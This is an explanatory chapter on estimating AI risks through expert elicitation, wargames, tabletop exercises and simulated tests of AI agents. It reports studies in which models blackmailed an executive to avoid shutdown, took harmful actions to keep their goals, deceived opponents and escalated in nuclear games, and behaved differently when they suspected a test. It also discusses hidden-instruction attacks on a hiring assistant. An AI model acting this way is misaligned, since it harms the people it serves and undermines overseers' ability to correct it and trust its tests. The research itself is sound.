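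*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* shows that answers to broad questions can be hard to interpret. Its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy, so one expert could have been thinking of an epidemic and another, who gave the same percentage, of a wave of bank fraud. The answers also don't give the chance of at least one catastrophe. It would be 85% if the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, but the risks are probably correlated and nobody asked the experts for the combined figure.

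SaferAI cites research from the 1980s and 1990s in which splitting a question into parts improved the estimates, but acknowledges that those results may not apply here. It also hasn't compared the two approaches, and it says that errors in combining the answers could cancel out the benefit of narrow questions. Correlations are one source of such errors, and the ransomware model's ten factors form 45 pairs that could be correlated. Workshop participants also doubted that extra detail helps when the data is poor.

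A forecasting experiment could settle much of the dispute. Organisers would choose losses that will be known within a year, such as ransomware damage in different industries, and randomly assign experts to answer directly, step by step, or step by step with the option to change the total after seeing it. They would later score both the best guesses and the ranges. The experiment would need dozens of separate outcomes, since one group could do best on a single year's total by luck. It should include industries where attacks or defences changed sharply, because the critic expects the formula to fail there. If the step-by-step group did well only in stable industries, the critic would be right about the cases that matter most.

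Even then, narrow questions would help in deciding which step to defend. Until someone runs the experiment, SaferAI's plan to ask both kinds of question is the best course. If the experts' direct answers are three times the formula's result, the organisers should find out what the experts are counting that the formula omits.

### Checking an estimate before the disaster

The most direct way to check a model is backtesting, which means applying it to a past period and comparing its results with what happened. This is difficult for AI misuse. Jackson and colleagues point out that sources often give different figures for the damage an attack did, and that databases of software flaws rarely record whether AI played a part. As with the epidemic estimates, a record with no disasters helps little, because 20 years without an event is strong evidence only against a yearly probability above about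 14%.

Smaller incidents provide evidence sooner. Suppose 1,000 employers use the hiring assistant, with similar filters and reviewers. According to the event tree, reviewers should stop about 50 leaks a year in total if the filter and the assistant fail independently, but about 300 if the two share a model. The supplier can count these near misses without waiting for someone to discover a theft. Near misses are less informative about a rare attack that defeats every safeguard at once.

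Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs most need checking. In the event tree, raising the reviewer's miss rate from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the result from 0.03 to 0.07 leaks a year. Raising the filter's miss rate from 0.1 to 0.6 raises it from 0.05 to 0.3, so the employer should test the filter first. Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the factors keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. A model can pass both checks and still be wrong, because neither reveals a factor everyone left out.

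To test experts' calibration, the organisers ask for ranges on questions whose answers they already know, then count how often the ranges contain the truth. An expert who claims 80% confidence on 20 questions should be right about 16 times. A well-calibrated expert would be very unlikely to be right only ten times, so the organisers could widen the ranges of an expert with that score or give them less weight. A 2019 study of how melting ice sheets will raise sea levels used a method of this kind, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke. SaferAI used its calibration exercises only as practice and gave all nine experts equal weight. Good calibration on known facts doesn't guarantee good judgment about unprecedented events.

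In partial validation, researchers test one piece of a model. For example, they could give a random half of a group of volunteers access to an AI system, ask everyone to complete one step of an attack in a safe environment, and compare the success rates with the experts' estimates. With 100 people in each half, they could measure each rate to within about ten percentage points. If two expert panels gave estimates 16.6 points apart, that could often show which panel was closer to the true rate, provided the volunteers resembled real attackers.

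Murray and colleagues tested their review process by falsifying three estimates in one scenario and rewriting the reasons to match. They warned the expert reviewer that some values might be false. When they raised the chance that attackers could run their code on a victim's computers from 50% to 85%, the reviewer suggested about 60%. All three of the reviewer's responses were closer to the original estimates than to the false ones. But the test used only three errors and one reviewer, who had been warned about them. The suggested 60% was also above the original estimate, so the false figure may have influenced the reviewer.

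Even a well-tested estimate can go out of date. The workshop participants wanted modellers to record the assumptions behind each number and the evidence for them, and to update the model whenever something important changes, not only on fixed dates. For example, a new version of the AI model behind the employer's assistant would mean repeating the tests used to estimate the first probability in the event tree.

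## Scenario exercises played by people

SaferAI's cybercrime models leave out how companies and governments would react to a wave of attacks. A tabletop exercise, which usually lasts a few hours, is one way to study such reactions.

### How an exercise is built

Organisers start with a question and choose roles to fit it. The employer in the hiring example might ask whether its staff could stop a leak of applicants' files on the day they discovered it. The roles might then be the head of recruitment, the IT manager, a lawyer and someone from the assistant's supplier.

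Each player gets private aims as well as the shared briefing. The head of recruitment has to fill 40 jobs by Friday and doesn't want to lose the assistant. The supplier's representative knows that another customer reported a similar leak last week, but would rather not mention it. Without private aims, the players might agree too easily, because everyone wants the leak to stop.

The exercise starts with an applicant phoning to say that a stranger has emailed him his own CV. The facilitator then introduces new events, called injects. After 20 minutes a second applicant complains, and later a journalist calls.

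The organisers also need rules for deciding what happens when players act. If the IT manager orders a shutdown, the facilitator can judge whether it works, look up the answer in a table or roll a die. In the debrief, the players drop their roles and compare what each knew and expected. The IT manager may have been waiting for recruitment to authorise the shutdown, while the head of recruitment assumed that IT had already done it.

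People often call such exercises wargames. RAND's *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016) requires a wargame to have at least two opposing sides with an equal opportunity to affect the outcome. By that standard, the employer's exercise is only a review of one side's procedures. It would become a wargame if another person played the thief and could change tactics in response to the staff.

In written scenario planning, which has no players, the writers describe several plausible futures and check how well a plan would work in each. The employer might write one page about a law that bans automated scoring, another about the supplier going bankrupt and a third about applicants who all use AI to write their applications. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) recalls the method's best-known success, when the oil company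 Shell used it to get through the 1973 oil crisis better than most of its competitors. Scenario planning can cover many futures with little effort, but the writers have to decide themselves how everyone would react.

### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a strategy game about competition to build advanced AI. Two teams play governments, normally those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft or Tencent. In each turn, which covers two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything. It also divides its research effort among technologies on a chart that shows which advances lead to others.

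All the teams commit to their moves before they learn the others' moves, and they can keep moves secret. The facilitator then works out the results from each team's budget and its scores for military, cyber and "soft" power, using dice where the result is uncertain. The AI at the top of the chart would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and a team that builds it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

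Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Most games had 8 to 12 players, though some at conferences had up to 60. In at least 39 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

The facilitators identified 12 recurring patterns. Spying and cyberattacks were widespread. Companies urged governments to take safety seriously but often neglected it themselves until late in the game. Teams tended to form national blocs, and in quite a few games the bloc that was falling behind attacked the leading bloc to stop it from finishing. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or build the technology jointly, and teams often secretly broke these agreements. Games tended to go better when states cooperated or players paused development before the final stage. But no team that was about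 to deploy the final technology held back because of safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

These conclusions rest partly on memory. The facilitators filled in a form after only 17 of the 43 games and wrote client reports for about a quarter, so at least 15 or so games had neither. A colleague who had not run any of the games gave each of the three facilitators the forms from their own games. As in the Delphi method, each listed observations separately before the three compared and grouped them, but they had been exchanging experiences for years. They acknowledge that they also designed the game and were among the paper's authors. The paper mostly reports "often" or "usually" where a count would be more useful, and a facilitator may remember one game that ended in nuclear war better than three uneventful ones. Observers who recorded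 the same types of events in every game would provide stronger evidence.

Some of the patterns also come from the rules. The facilitators report that governments react slowly, but they designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. They also report that China behaves more predictably than the United States and does more to reduce risk. Most of the players came from Europe and North America, and the facilitators doubt that confident portrayals of China are accurate. The finding is better evidence of how those players imagine China than of what its government would do.

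The refusal to delay deployment is harder to attribute to the rules, because the facilitators offered an alternative. But the game had victory conditions, and to win, players may take risks they wouldn't take in office.

### Exercises by RAND and AI companies

RAND, an American research organisation, runs shorter exercises about AI crises. Girven, a member of the team, says it ran 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios. Each session lasts two hours and needs no preparation, so busy officials can take part.

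Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four sessions of one scenario in *Infinite Potential*. The players act as senior members of the US National Security Council, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second turn, a week later, investigators have established that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide. Note-takers record the issues players argue about and the tools and plans they wish they had.

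The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent further moves around Taiwan. If an AI had escaped control, they wanted China's help to shut down networks quickly. They saw these responses as incompatible, so they wanted a faster way to identify the source of an attack. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. Many doubted that the government could shut down selected robots and vehicles, or that it had a plan for doing so.

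Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts, mainly from RAND. The results therefore partly reflect what analysts think officials would need. RAND wrote the second turn in advance, so nothing the players did in the first turn could stop the AI from spreading. The sessions can show which tools players wanted, but not whether those tools would have worked.

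*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises in the same format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-funded AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer would no longer solve the problem. The officials had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis, and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had no independent way to check what the developer told them about its model's risks.

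AI companies are also preparing for the political aftermath of a disaster, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). Raw Story's summary of that report, *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), says leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are rehearsing for a possible backlash from the public and Washington, most likely after a major cyberattack. Such an exercise could help a company protect its position without teaching it much about how to limit the damage.

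### What one session can establish

One session is enough to show that a course of events is conceivable. In Intelligence Rising, players who were losing the race attacked the leader because they saw its success as a threat to their own survival. A planner who had ruled out such an attack would have to explain which step is unrealistic. An analyst could add the attack to an event tree but would need another source for its probability.

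One session can also reveal a gap in a plan, which is often the most reliable kind of result because the organisers can check it outside the game. Although the European scenario was fictional, each government can check its own documents for a threshold for declaring a crisis.

Exercises are particularly good at revealing that two bodies each expect the other to act, since each body's own plan may look complete. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an American simulation in which players represented different government departments and had to coordinate during a possible loss of control at an AI company. The results depend heavily on who takes part. If the employer's real IT manager and head of recruitment each wait for the other to switch off the assistant, the employer has found a real problem, whereas consultants playing those roles would show only what consultants assume.

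A session in which everything goes well proves much less. The staff may have been lucky, or the facilitator may have chosen easy injects.

### Why the share of bad endings is not a probability

Suppose 30 of 43 games ended in disaster. It would be tempting to conclude that the real future has about a 70% chance of ending badly, but the figure would depend heavily on the rules. In Intelligence Rising, several teams often finish the most advanced AI in the same turn. Each rolls separately for safety, and the story ends badly if any of the systems is unsafe. If each system is safe with probability q and n teams finish, the chance of a bad ending from these rolls is

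1 − qⁿ

With invented values for q, the results would be:

| Chance that each system is safe | One team finishes | Two teams finish | Three teams finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 3 | 33% | 56% | 70% |
| 5 in 6 | 17% | 31% | 42% |

If a designer made the roll easier, the share of disasters when three teams finish would fall by 28 percentage points, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI.

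Playing more games gives a more precise estimate of how the game tends to end, but it doesn't make the game a better guide to real events, because every game uses the same rules. If about half of 43 independent games end a certain way, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points. With 4,300 games, it would be 1.5 points. The games aren't fully independent, though, because the same few facilitators judge the players' actions and learn from one another.

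Players' beliefs affect the result, and the players are not a random sample of the people who would make the real decisions. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe another RAND scenario, Two Moonshots, in a report also titled *Infinite Potential*. It concerned artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people at any intellectual task. Players who thought that whoever built it first would gain a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response. Inviting more people with that view would probably lead to more aggressive games.

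### Do exercises improve foresight or preparedness?

The best evidence that scenario exercises can predict people's decisions comes from role-playing real conflicts whose outcomes the researchers knew. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) compared ways of predicting the decisions made in eight conflicts. Forecasts from people who acted out the conflict were right 62% of the time, compared with 31% for game theorists and 32% for students who used only their judgement. In *Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011), groups of novices who acted out nine conflicts predicted 60% of the decisions correctly.

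Acting out a conflict may help because each side's decision depends on what the other does, which is hard to work out alone. But eight or nine conflicts are a small sample, however many people forecast each one. The accuracy figure is also only the share of decisions the method predicted correctly across conflicts with known outcomes. No such record exists for the race to build advanced AI, so a single exercise about that race doesn't give the probability of its outcome.

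Intelligence Rising has been partly checked against real events. Its designers made AI progress in the game faster than they expected in reality, and the game's pace proved more accurate than their own forecasts. But the game focused on large companies such as Alphabet, while smaller ones such as OpenAI took the lead. In *Professional Wargaming*, Curry (2020) found similar problems in military games, many of which turned out to contain major errors, but still considered the games useful.

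There is less evidence that exercises improve preparedness. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of tabletop exercises for emergencies with many casualties. Ten studies measured what participants thought of the exercise, and ten measured what they learned. Only two measured participants' behaviour afterwards, and three measured results for the organisation.

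One of those studies followed an exercise in England about a suicide bombing and a gun attack. Participants later used what they had practised in the response to the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, and the study reported that casualties were better distributed among hospitals. However, a single emergency can't show how well the same services would have coped without the exercise.

In public health, *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) identified 15 relevant studies, only six of which gave enough information to meet more than half of the quality criteria. Exercises help organisations find gaps in their plans, but researchers have rarely tested whether those organisations perform better in real emergencies. For military exercises, Halldale's *Gaming the Wargames* quotes two defence analysts who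 likewise found little or no empirical research showing that wargames improve learning or problem solving.

The employer could collect its own evidence by randomly choosing half of its offices to hold the exercise, then sending every office an unannounced test leak three months later and timing how long staff take to switch off the assistant. If both groups were equally slow, it should spend the money on a better filter.

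### Language models in place of players

Human players are expensive and hard to schedule, so researchers have tried replacing them with language models. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the two directly. In the study, 214 national security experts formed 48 teams and played a game in which they advised the US president on a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models then played the same game, each simulating a whole team's discussion.

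GPT-3.5 and the humans showed no statistically significant difference in how often they chose 16 of the game's 21 possible actions. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, however, the comparison could have missed moderate differences. The newer models were no closer to the humans, and some of the remaining differences were important. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, for example, were more willing than the experts to let a new AI weapon choose targets automatically.

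The simulated discussions were also too harmonious. Lamparth and colleagues told the models to play teams of pacifists or of aggressive sociopaths, and found no significant difference between the teams' decisions. This is a serious weakness because an exercise depends on players who want different things.

A later study, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), compared six newer models with human results in four crisis simulations. The models' choices were close to the humans' at first but diverged in later rounds. The models' stated reasons were mainly about stability and cooperation, with little about how to outmanoeuvre an opponent.

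The three models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, behaved very differently. Payne had them play 21 nuclear crises against one another or against copies of themselves. They deceived their opponents, and all three readily crossed the nuclear threshold. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all these games were in English and asks whether another language would make the models more restrained. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment in which five older models played eight countries over 14 simulated days and also tended to escalate.

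The two experiments that found escalation had no human players in the same game, so they can't show whether people would have been more careful. Together with the cooperative language that Solopova and colleagues observed, their results suggest that a model's choices depend heavily on the game, the instructions and the model used. These results are useful to anyone who plans to let an AI system give military advice, because they concern the system's own behaviour, but they are a poor basis for predicting what human leaders would do.

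Models could still help organisers prepare. The employer could run its leak exercise a hundred times with models as players to find injects that make no sense or rules that leave players with nothing to do. It would need its own staff for the real session, because a model playing the IT manager wouldn't reveal that the actual IT manager is waiting for a call from recruitment.

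## Running AI systems through simulated situations

The employer can also test the hiring assistant itself by running it in a copy of the office network where no email reaches anyone. A run costs little, so the employer can repeat it hundreds of times with applications that contain hidden instructions.

Asking a model what it would do is easier than simulating the situation, but less reliable. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) used a simulator to follow up a July 2026 security incident at the UK's AI Security Institute. As investigators edited the model's summary of its earlier work in more places, the model, when asked, more often identified an attack as harmful to a real person and outside its task, but it attacked just as often.

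### The parts of a simulation

A software simulation has five parts:

- The generator produces situations. For the employer, this could be a program that inserts hidden instructions into old applications.
- The environment stands in for the world. It contains fake files and a fake mail server that respond to what the assistant does.
- The system under test is the assistant, with the same instructions and permissions as in real use.
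- The judge decides what happened in each run. A short program can check whether a file went to an unknown address, but deciding whether a reply revealed too much takes a person or another AI model.
- The counting rule turns the judge's verdicts into a failure rate. The employer has to decide, for example, whether an email that the assistant drafted but didn't send counts as a failure.

Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) automated most of this work in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*. One AI agent writes situations in which a model might gain from deception or similar behaviour. Another rejects any that are implausible or too similar to earlier ones, and others write the final prompt and a checklist of warning signs. An AI judge then ticks the signs it finds in the model's answer and reasoning. Each sign has a weight, and a run counts as a failure if the ticked signs make up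 more than 30% of the total weight.

By that rule, 11 models failed between 14% and 73% of the 1,052 situations. The best model, GLM-5, failed 14%, but it would have failed 26% if a single ticked sign counted as a failure. The two worst models would also have swapped places.

### Replaying fatal crashes

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses simulation because severe crashes are too rare to study on the road. Measuring a system's effect on fatal crashes would take more than 10 billion miles of driving, according to estimates cited in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021). The researchers, all from Waymo, therefore replayed crashes between human drivers in simulation to see what the company's software would have done.

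The study started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed them from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing who would use the results or why. The study excluded crashes with missing records, roads that had changed or had speed limits above 45 mph, and road users unlike a Waymo car, such as motorcyclists, which left 72 crashes. In simulations of these crashes, Waymo's software replaced one driver at a time. It took the place of 52 initiators, whose unexpected move began the crash, and 39 responders, who had to react.

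Replacing a driver changes the timing. If the original driver was speeding and the software keeps to the limit, the two cars may never meet, and the simulation would count this as an easy success. Scanlon and colleagues therefore adjusted the starting point so that the cars would collide if neither reacted. They also had the other driver take no evasive action, which usually made the test harder.

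They judged each crash by its risk of serious injury, which they estimated from the speed and angle of impact. They ran every case five times and kept the worst result.

| Driver replaced | Cases | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Crash unchanged | Crash more severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

In all three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the car from behind. The improvement varied widely across the four less severe crashes. The risk of serious injury fell from 48% to 37% in one and from 11% to 0.7% in another. The software avoided 20 of the 32 responder crashes without braking or steering hard, mostly by slowing down early.

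The perfect score for initiators is less impressive than it looks, because many of the human initiators had run a red light or drifted out of their lane, which software designed to follow the rules should rarely do. Human crashes also can't reveal mistakes that only software makes, as Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge. Their reconstructions mostly left out other traffic, and the simulated sensors always performed at their average level, so a few near misses could have been crashes on a real road.

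### An agent with an inbox

Language-model agents don't have a comparable record of past accidents, so researchers have to invent the situations. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study, Lynch, Wright and colleagues put models in charge of email at a fictional company. The models could read in the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut them down that afternoon. The researchers tested 16 models and counted how often each threatened to expose him. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs.

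The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown. The result shows that the models were capable of blackmail under pressure, but not how often an AI assistant would attempt it in ordinary office work.

In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) measured how much the rate of harmful actions depends on the simulation's design. They tested one older model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 94 conflicts in which it could keep its assigned goal only by doing something harmful. They put the same conflicts into three versions of a simulated mailbox and ran each version 1,880 times.

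| What the model had to work out | Runs that ended in harm |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the emails were open and the prompt explained that only the harmful action would save the goal | 45% |
| Which action would save the goal: the emails were open | 25% |
| Both the facts and the action: the model had to find the emails | 3% |

The third version is the most realistic, and its low rate seems to suggest that the model usually refused. In fact, 84% of those runs ended without either the harmful action or a refusal. Jaipersaud and Creager separate the two explanations with a simple formula:

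harmful runs = runs that reach a decision × harmful share of those decisions

For the third version this is roughly 0.16 × 0.175 = 0.028, or about 3%. About one decision in six was harmful. A more capable model might find the emails and reach a decision far more often, and the 3% is little reassurance about what it would decide.

The format of the answer also affected the results. When Jaipersaud and Creager put all the facts in one prompt and the model described its next step in a sentence, it chose harm 48% of the time. When it had to pick one of five software tools, it chose harm 74% of the time. An employer whose assistant acts through tools should therefore test it with those tools.

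### Several agents at once

Testing agents one at a time can't reveal problems that arise between them. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. They built 77 scenarios in four settings:

- Researchers share a budget for running AI jobs overnight.
- Programmers share a queue for adding code before a deadline.
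- Urgent patients phone a clinic that has no free appointments.
- Groups of people share a food order, restaurant reservation or trip booking.

The scenarios varied in their requests and limits, such as budget or time. Only some teams could exchange messages. Paliskara and colleagues tested up to five models in each setting, usually running each scenario 20 times per arrangement. They calculated the group's results from the environment's records, so the main scores didn't depend on an AI judge.

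The single agent did better on average in all four settings. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of them:

| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | Separate agents with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Code queue | Value of code added in time, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

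In the fourth setting, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

The causes differed between settings. In the budget setting, many agents in large teams did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, someone nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often checked out before receiving it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, and 73% then succeeded. But 46% succeeded when they reran the orders unchanged, so the rule accounts for only part of the improvement.

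More communication didn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams scored 81% without direct messages and 70% with them, perhaps partly because all the agents could read shared patient notes. Better instructions about booking raised the messaging teams' score to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. Separate agents therefore don't have to do worse than a single agent, but the fixes were specific to each setting.

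*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows even more clearly why testers have to evaluate the whole group, not just each agent's choices. In one experiment, 24 groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete. The researchers gave each agent a number, either the same one for the whole group or a different one for each member. Across all the groups, agents running on a model called Sol chose one of the resources almost equally often in both conditions, 160 and 158 times out of 216. But groups whose agents shared a number completed an average of 5.1 jobs, compared with 7.3 for groups with different numbers.

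### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the employer runs its assistant on 300 applications, each with different hidden instructions, and it never obeys. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If the assistant fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 runs, the bound is about 1%. The event tree's assumed rate of 5% would have produced about 15 failures, so the employer would have good reason to lower it.

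The bound means that an assistant with a failure rate of 1% or more would have at most a 5% chance of passing all 300 runs. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 1%. An assistant that fails once in 500 runs would pass 55% of the time, so the test can hardly distinguish it from a perfect one. A single failure in 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, the employer would need 30,000 runs without a failure.

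The runs also have to be independent. If the employer tries 30 hidden texts ten times each, it has 300 runs, but the assistant may treat the same text the same way every time. In that case the runs contain only 30 separate pieces of evidence, and the bound is about 10%. With m runs per text and a correlation of ρ between runs on the same text, the effective number of runs is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

A correlation of 0.5 would leave the employer with 55 effective runs and a bound of about 5.5%.

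In Waymo's crash study, repeating a case never changed whether a crash occurred, so the 52 initiator cases count as 52 runs, not 260. Even if future situations resemble those 52, having no crashes in them only puts an upper limit of about 6% on the failure rate.

### Testing rare situations more often than they occur

Only 20 of the employer's 5,000 applications a year contain hidden instructions. If the employer tested 600 applications chosen at random, it would expect only two or three to contain them. Testers therefore oversample rare situations and correct for this afterwards.

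Suppose the employer tests 300 applications with hidden instructions and 300 ordinary ones. The assistant tries to send a file to an outsider in 15 of the first group and none of the second. The combined rate of 15 in 600, or 2.5%, would be a gross overestimate for real use, where hidden instructions appear in only 0.4% of applications. The employer should weight each group by its real share:

0.004 × 15/300 + 0.996 × 0/300 = 0.0002

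That is one failure in 5,000 applications, or one a year. The general method, called importance sampling, weights each run by its situation's frequency in reality divided by its frequency in the test. An application with hidden instructions gets a weight of 0.004/0.5 = 0.008, and an ordinary one gets about 2.

The correction depends on accurate real-world frequencies. If 40 applications a year contain hidden instructions, the expected number of failures doubles. Oversampling also leaves fewer runs for ordinary situations, where even a low failure rate can matter. Even if the system has no failures in 300 ordinary applications, its failure rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean about 50 failures a year. Weighting also can't correct for situations that the generator never produces.

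The Waymo study is an extreme case of oversampling, since every situation in it was a fatal crash. Scanlon and colleagues didn't convert their results into a rate per mile, which would also have required knowing how often the software gets into such situations.

### Unrealistic situations and unreliable judges

The 3/n bound on the failure rate applies to real use only if the test resembles real use. Three hundred runs without a failure on instructions hidden as white text on a white page are weak evidence about how the system will handle instructions hidden in a photograph.

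Some researchers ask people to rate how realistic their situations are. Two experts gave a sample of 70 situations from Kumarage and colleagues an average of 2.5 out of 3 for realism, close to the 2.7 that three AI models gave the full set. The gap was wider on whether the situations gave a model a real opportunity to misbehave, which the experts rated 2.3 and the AI models rated 2.9. One of those AI models had also generated the situations, so its ratings may be too high. A realistic situation may also be rare in practice, so testers can't tell from a high realism rating how much weight to give it.

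Judges also make mistakes. In the mailbox study, one of the researchers checked 30 runs and agreed with the AI judge on 25. With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 66% to 93%. Errors at that rate alone can't explain the fall from 45% to 3%. But the 3% is uncertain, because a judge that wrongly flagged two runs in every hundred would account for most of it.

When a judge misses failures, the bound is too low. If it detects a share s of them, the bound becomes

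3 / (n × s)

A judge that misses half the failures raises the employer's bound from 1% to 2%. Testers can estimate s by planting known failures among the runs. They should use a simple program as the judge where possible. Paliskara and colleagues used one for their main results, but they relied on AI judges to identify invented claims and didn't check those verdicts against human judgments.

### When a model recognises a test

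A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or worse if it concludes that its actions have no consequences. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three families of closed models.

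Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, but a model that can do this may not consider the possibility unprompted. The real conversations in their study also came from public collections, which may differ from what a company's users send.

*SayDo* (2026) looked for cases where models controlling simulated robots expressed suspicion, without being asked, that they were being tested. In dangerous tasks where the model's reasoning was visible, this suspicion appeared in 19% of runs with a single prompt, but only 6% of runs where the model controlled the robot step by step. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where it expressed suspicion and 39% of its other runs.

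Lynch and colleagues found a larger difference in the blackmail study. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 7% of those where it wrote that the situation was a test. Neither comparison proves that suspicion caused the better behaviour, because the runs that looked artificial may have differed in other ways. A model can also suspect a test and still act harmfully. In one *SayDo* run, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response to a simulated test, but decided that the testers probably wanted the dangerous action and carried it out.

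For the employer, recognition reduces the number of useful runs. If the assistant recognises a share a of the tests and always behaves well in those, the bound on its failure rate in real use becomes

3 / (n × (1 − a))

If the system recognised 80% of the 300 tests as tests, only 60 would provide evidence about real use, and the upper bound on its failure rate would be 5%. If the judge also missed half the failures, the bound would rise to 10%.

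Models' awareness of being tested already limits what researchers can conclude. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of one comparison because the model was too aware of the simulation for its results to be trusted. In tests by Kumarage and colleagues, GLM-4.7 failed 71% of the situations and its successor, GLM-5, failed 14%, but the researchers couldn't determine whether GLM-5 was safer or better at spotting tests.

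Testers can at least find out which part of a test makes it recognizable. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes running tasks from real use in the same test environment as the invented ones. If the hiring assistant treats even last year's genuine applications as a possible test, the environment is the problem, perhaps because the fake mail server contains no old messages. If it treats only the invented applications that way, the employer should rewrite them.

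### A good average with a specific failure

Data from real driving avoid the problem of artificial tests, but an average can hide failures in particular situations. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Yet on November 5, 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

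The two facts are compatible. Waymo says these incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so they wouldn't have appeared in a count of injury crashes. Construction closures probably also account for a tiny share of the miles. The 2021 crash simulations couldn't have revealed the problem because they left out roads with speed limits above 45 mph. Waymo had known about it since May, when similar incidents led to a pause and corrective measures, but its cars continued to enter construction zones.

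Results can also vary between places. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that found 1.28 Waymo crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the difference by city, which ranges from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco, so a passenger in San Francisco would learn more from the local figure.

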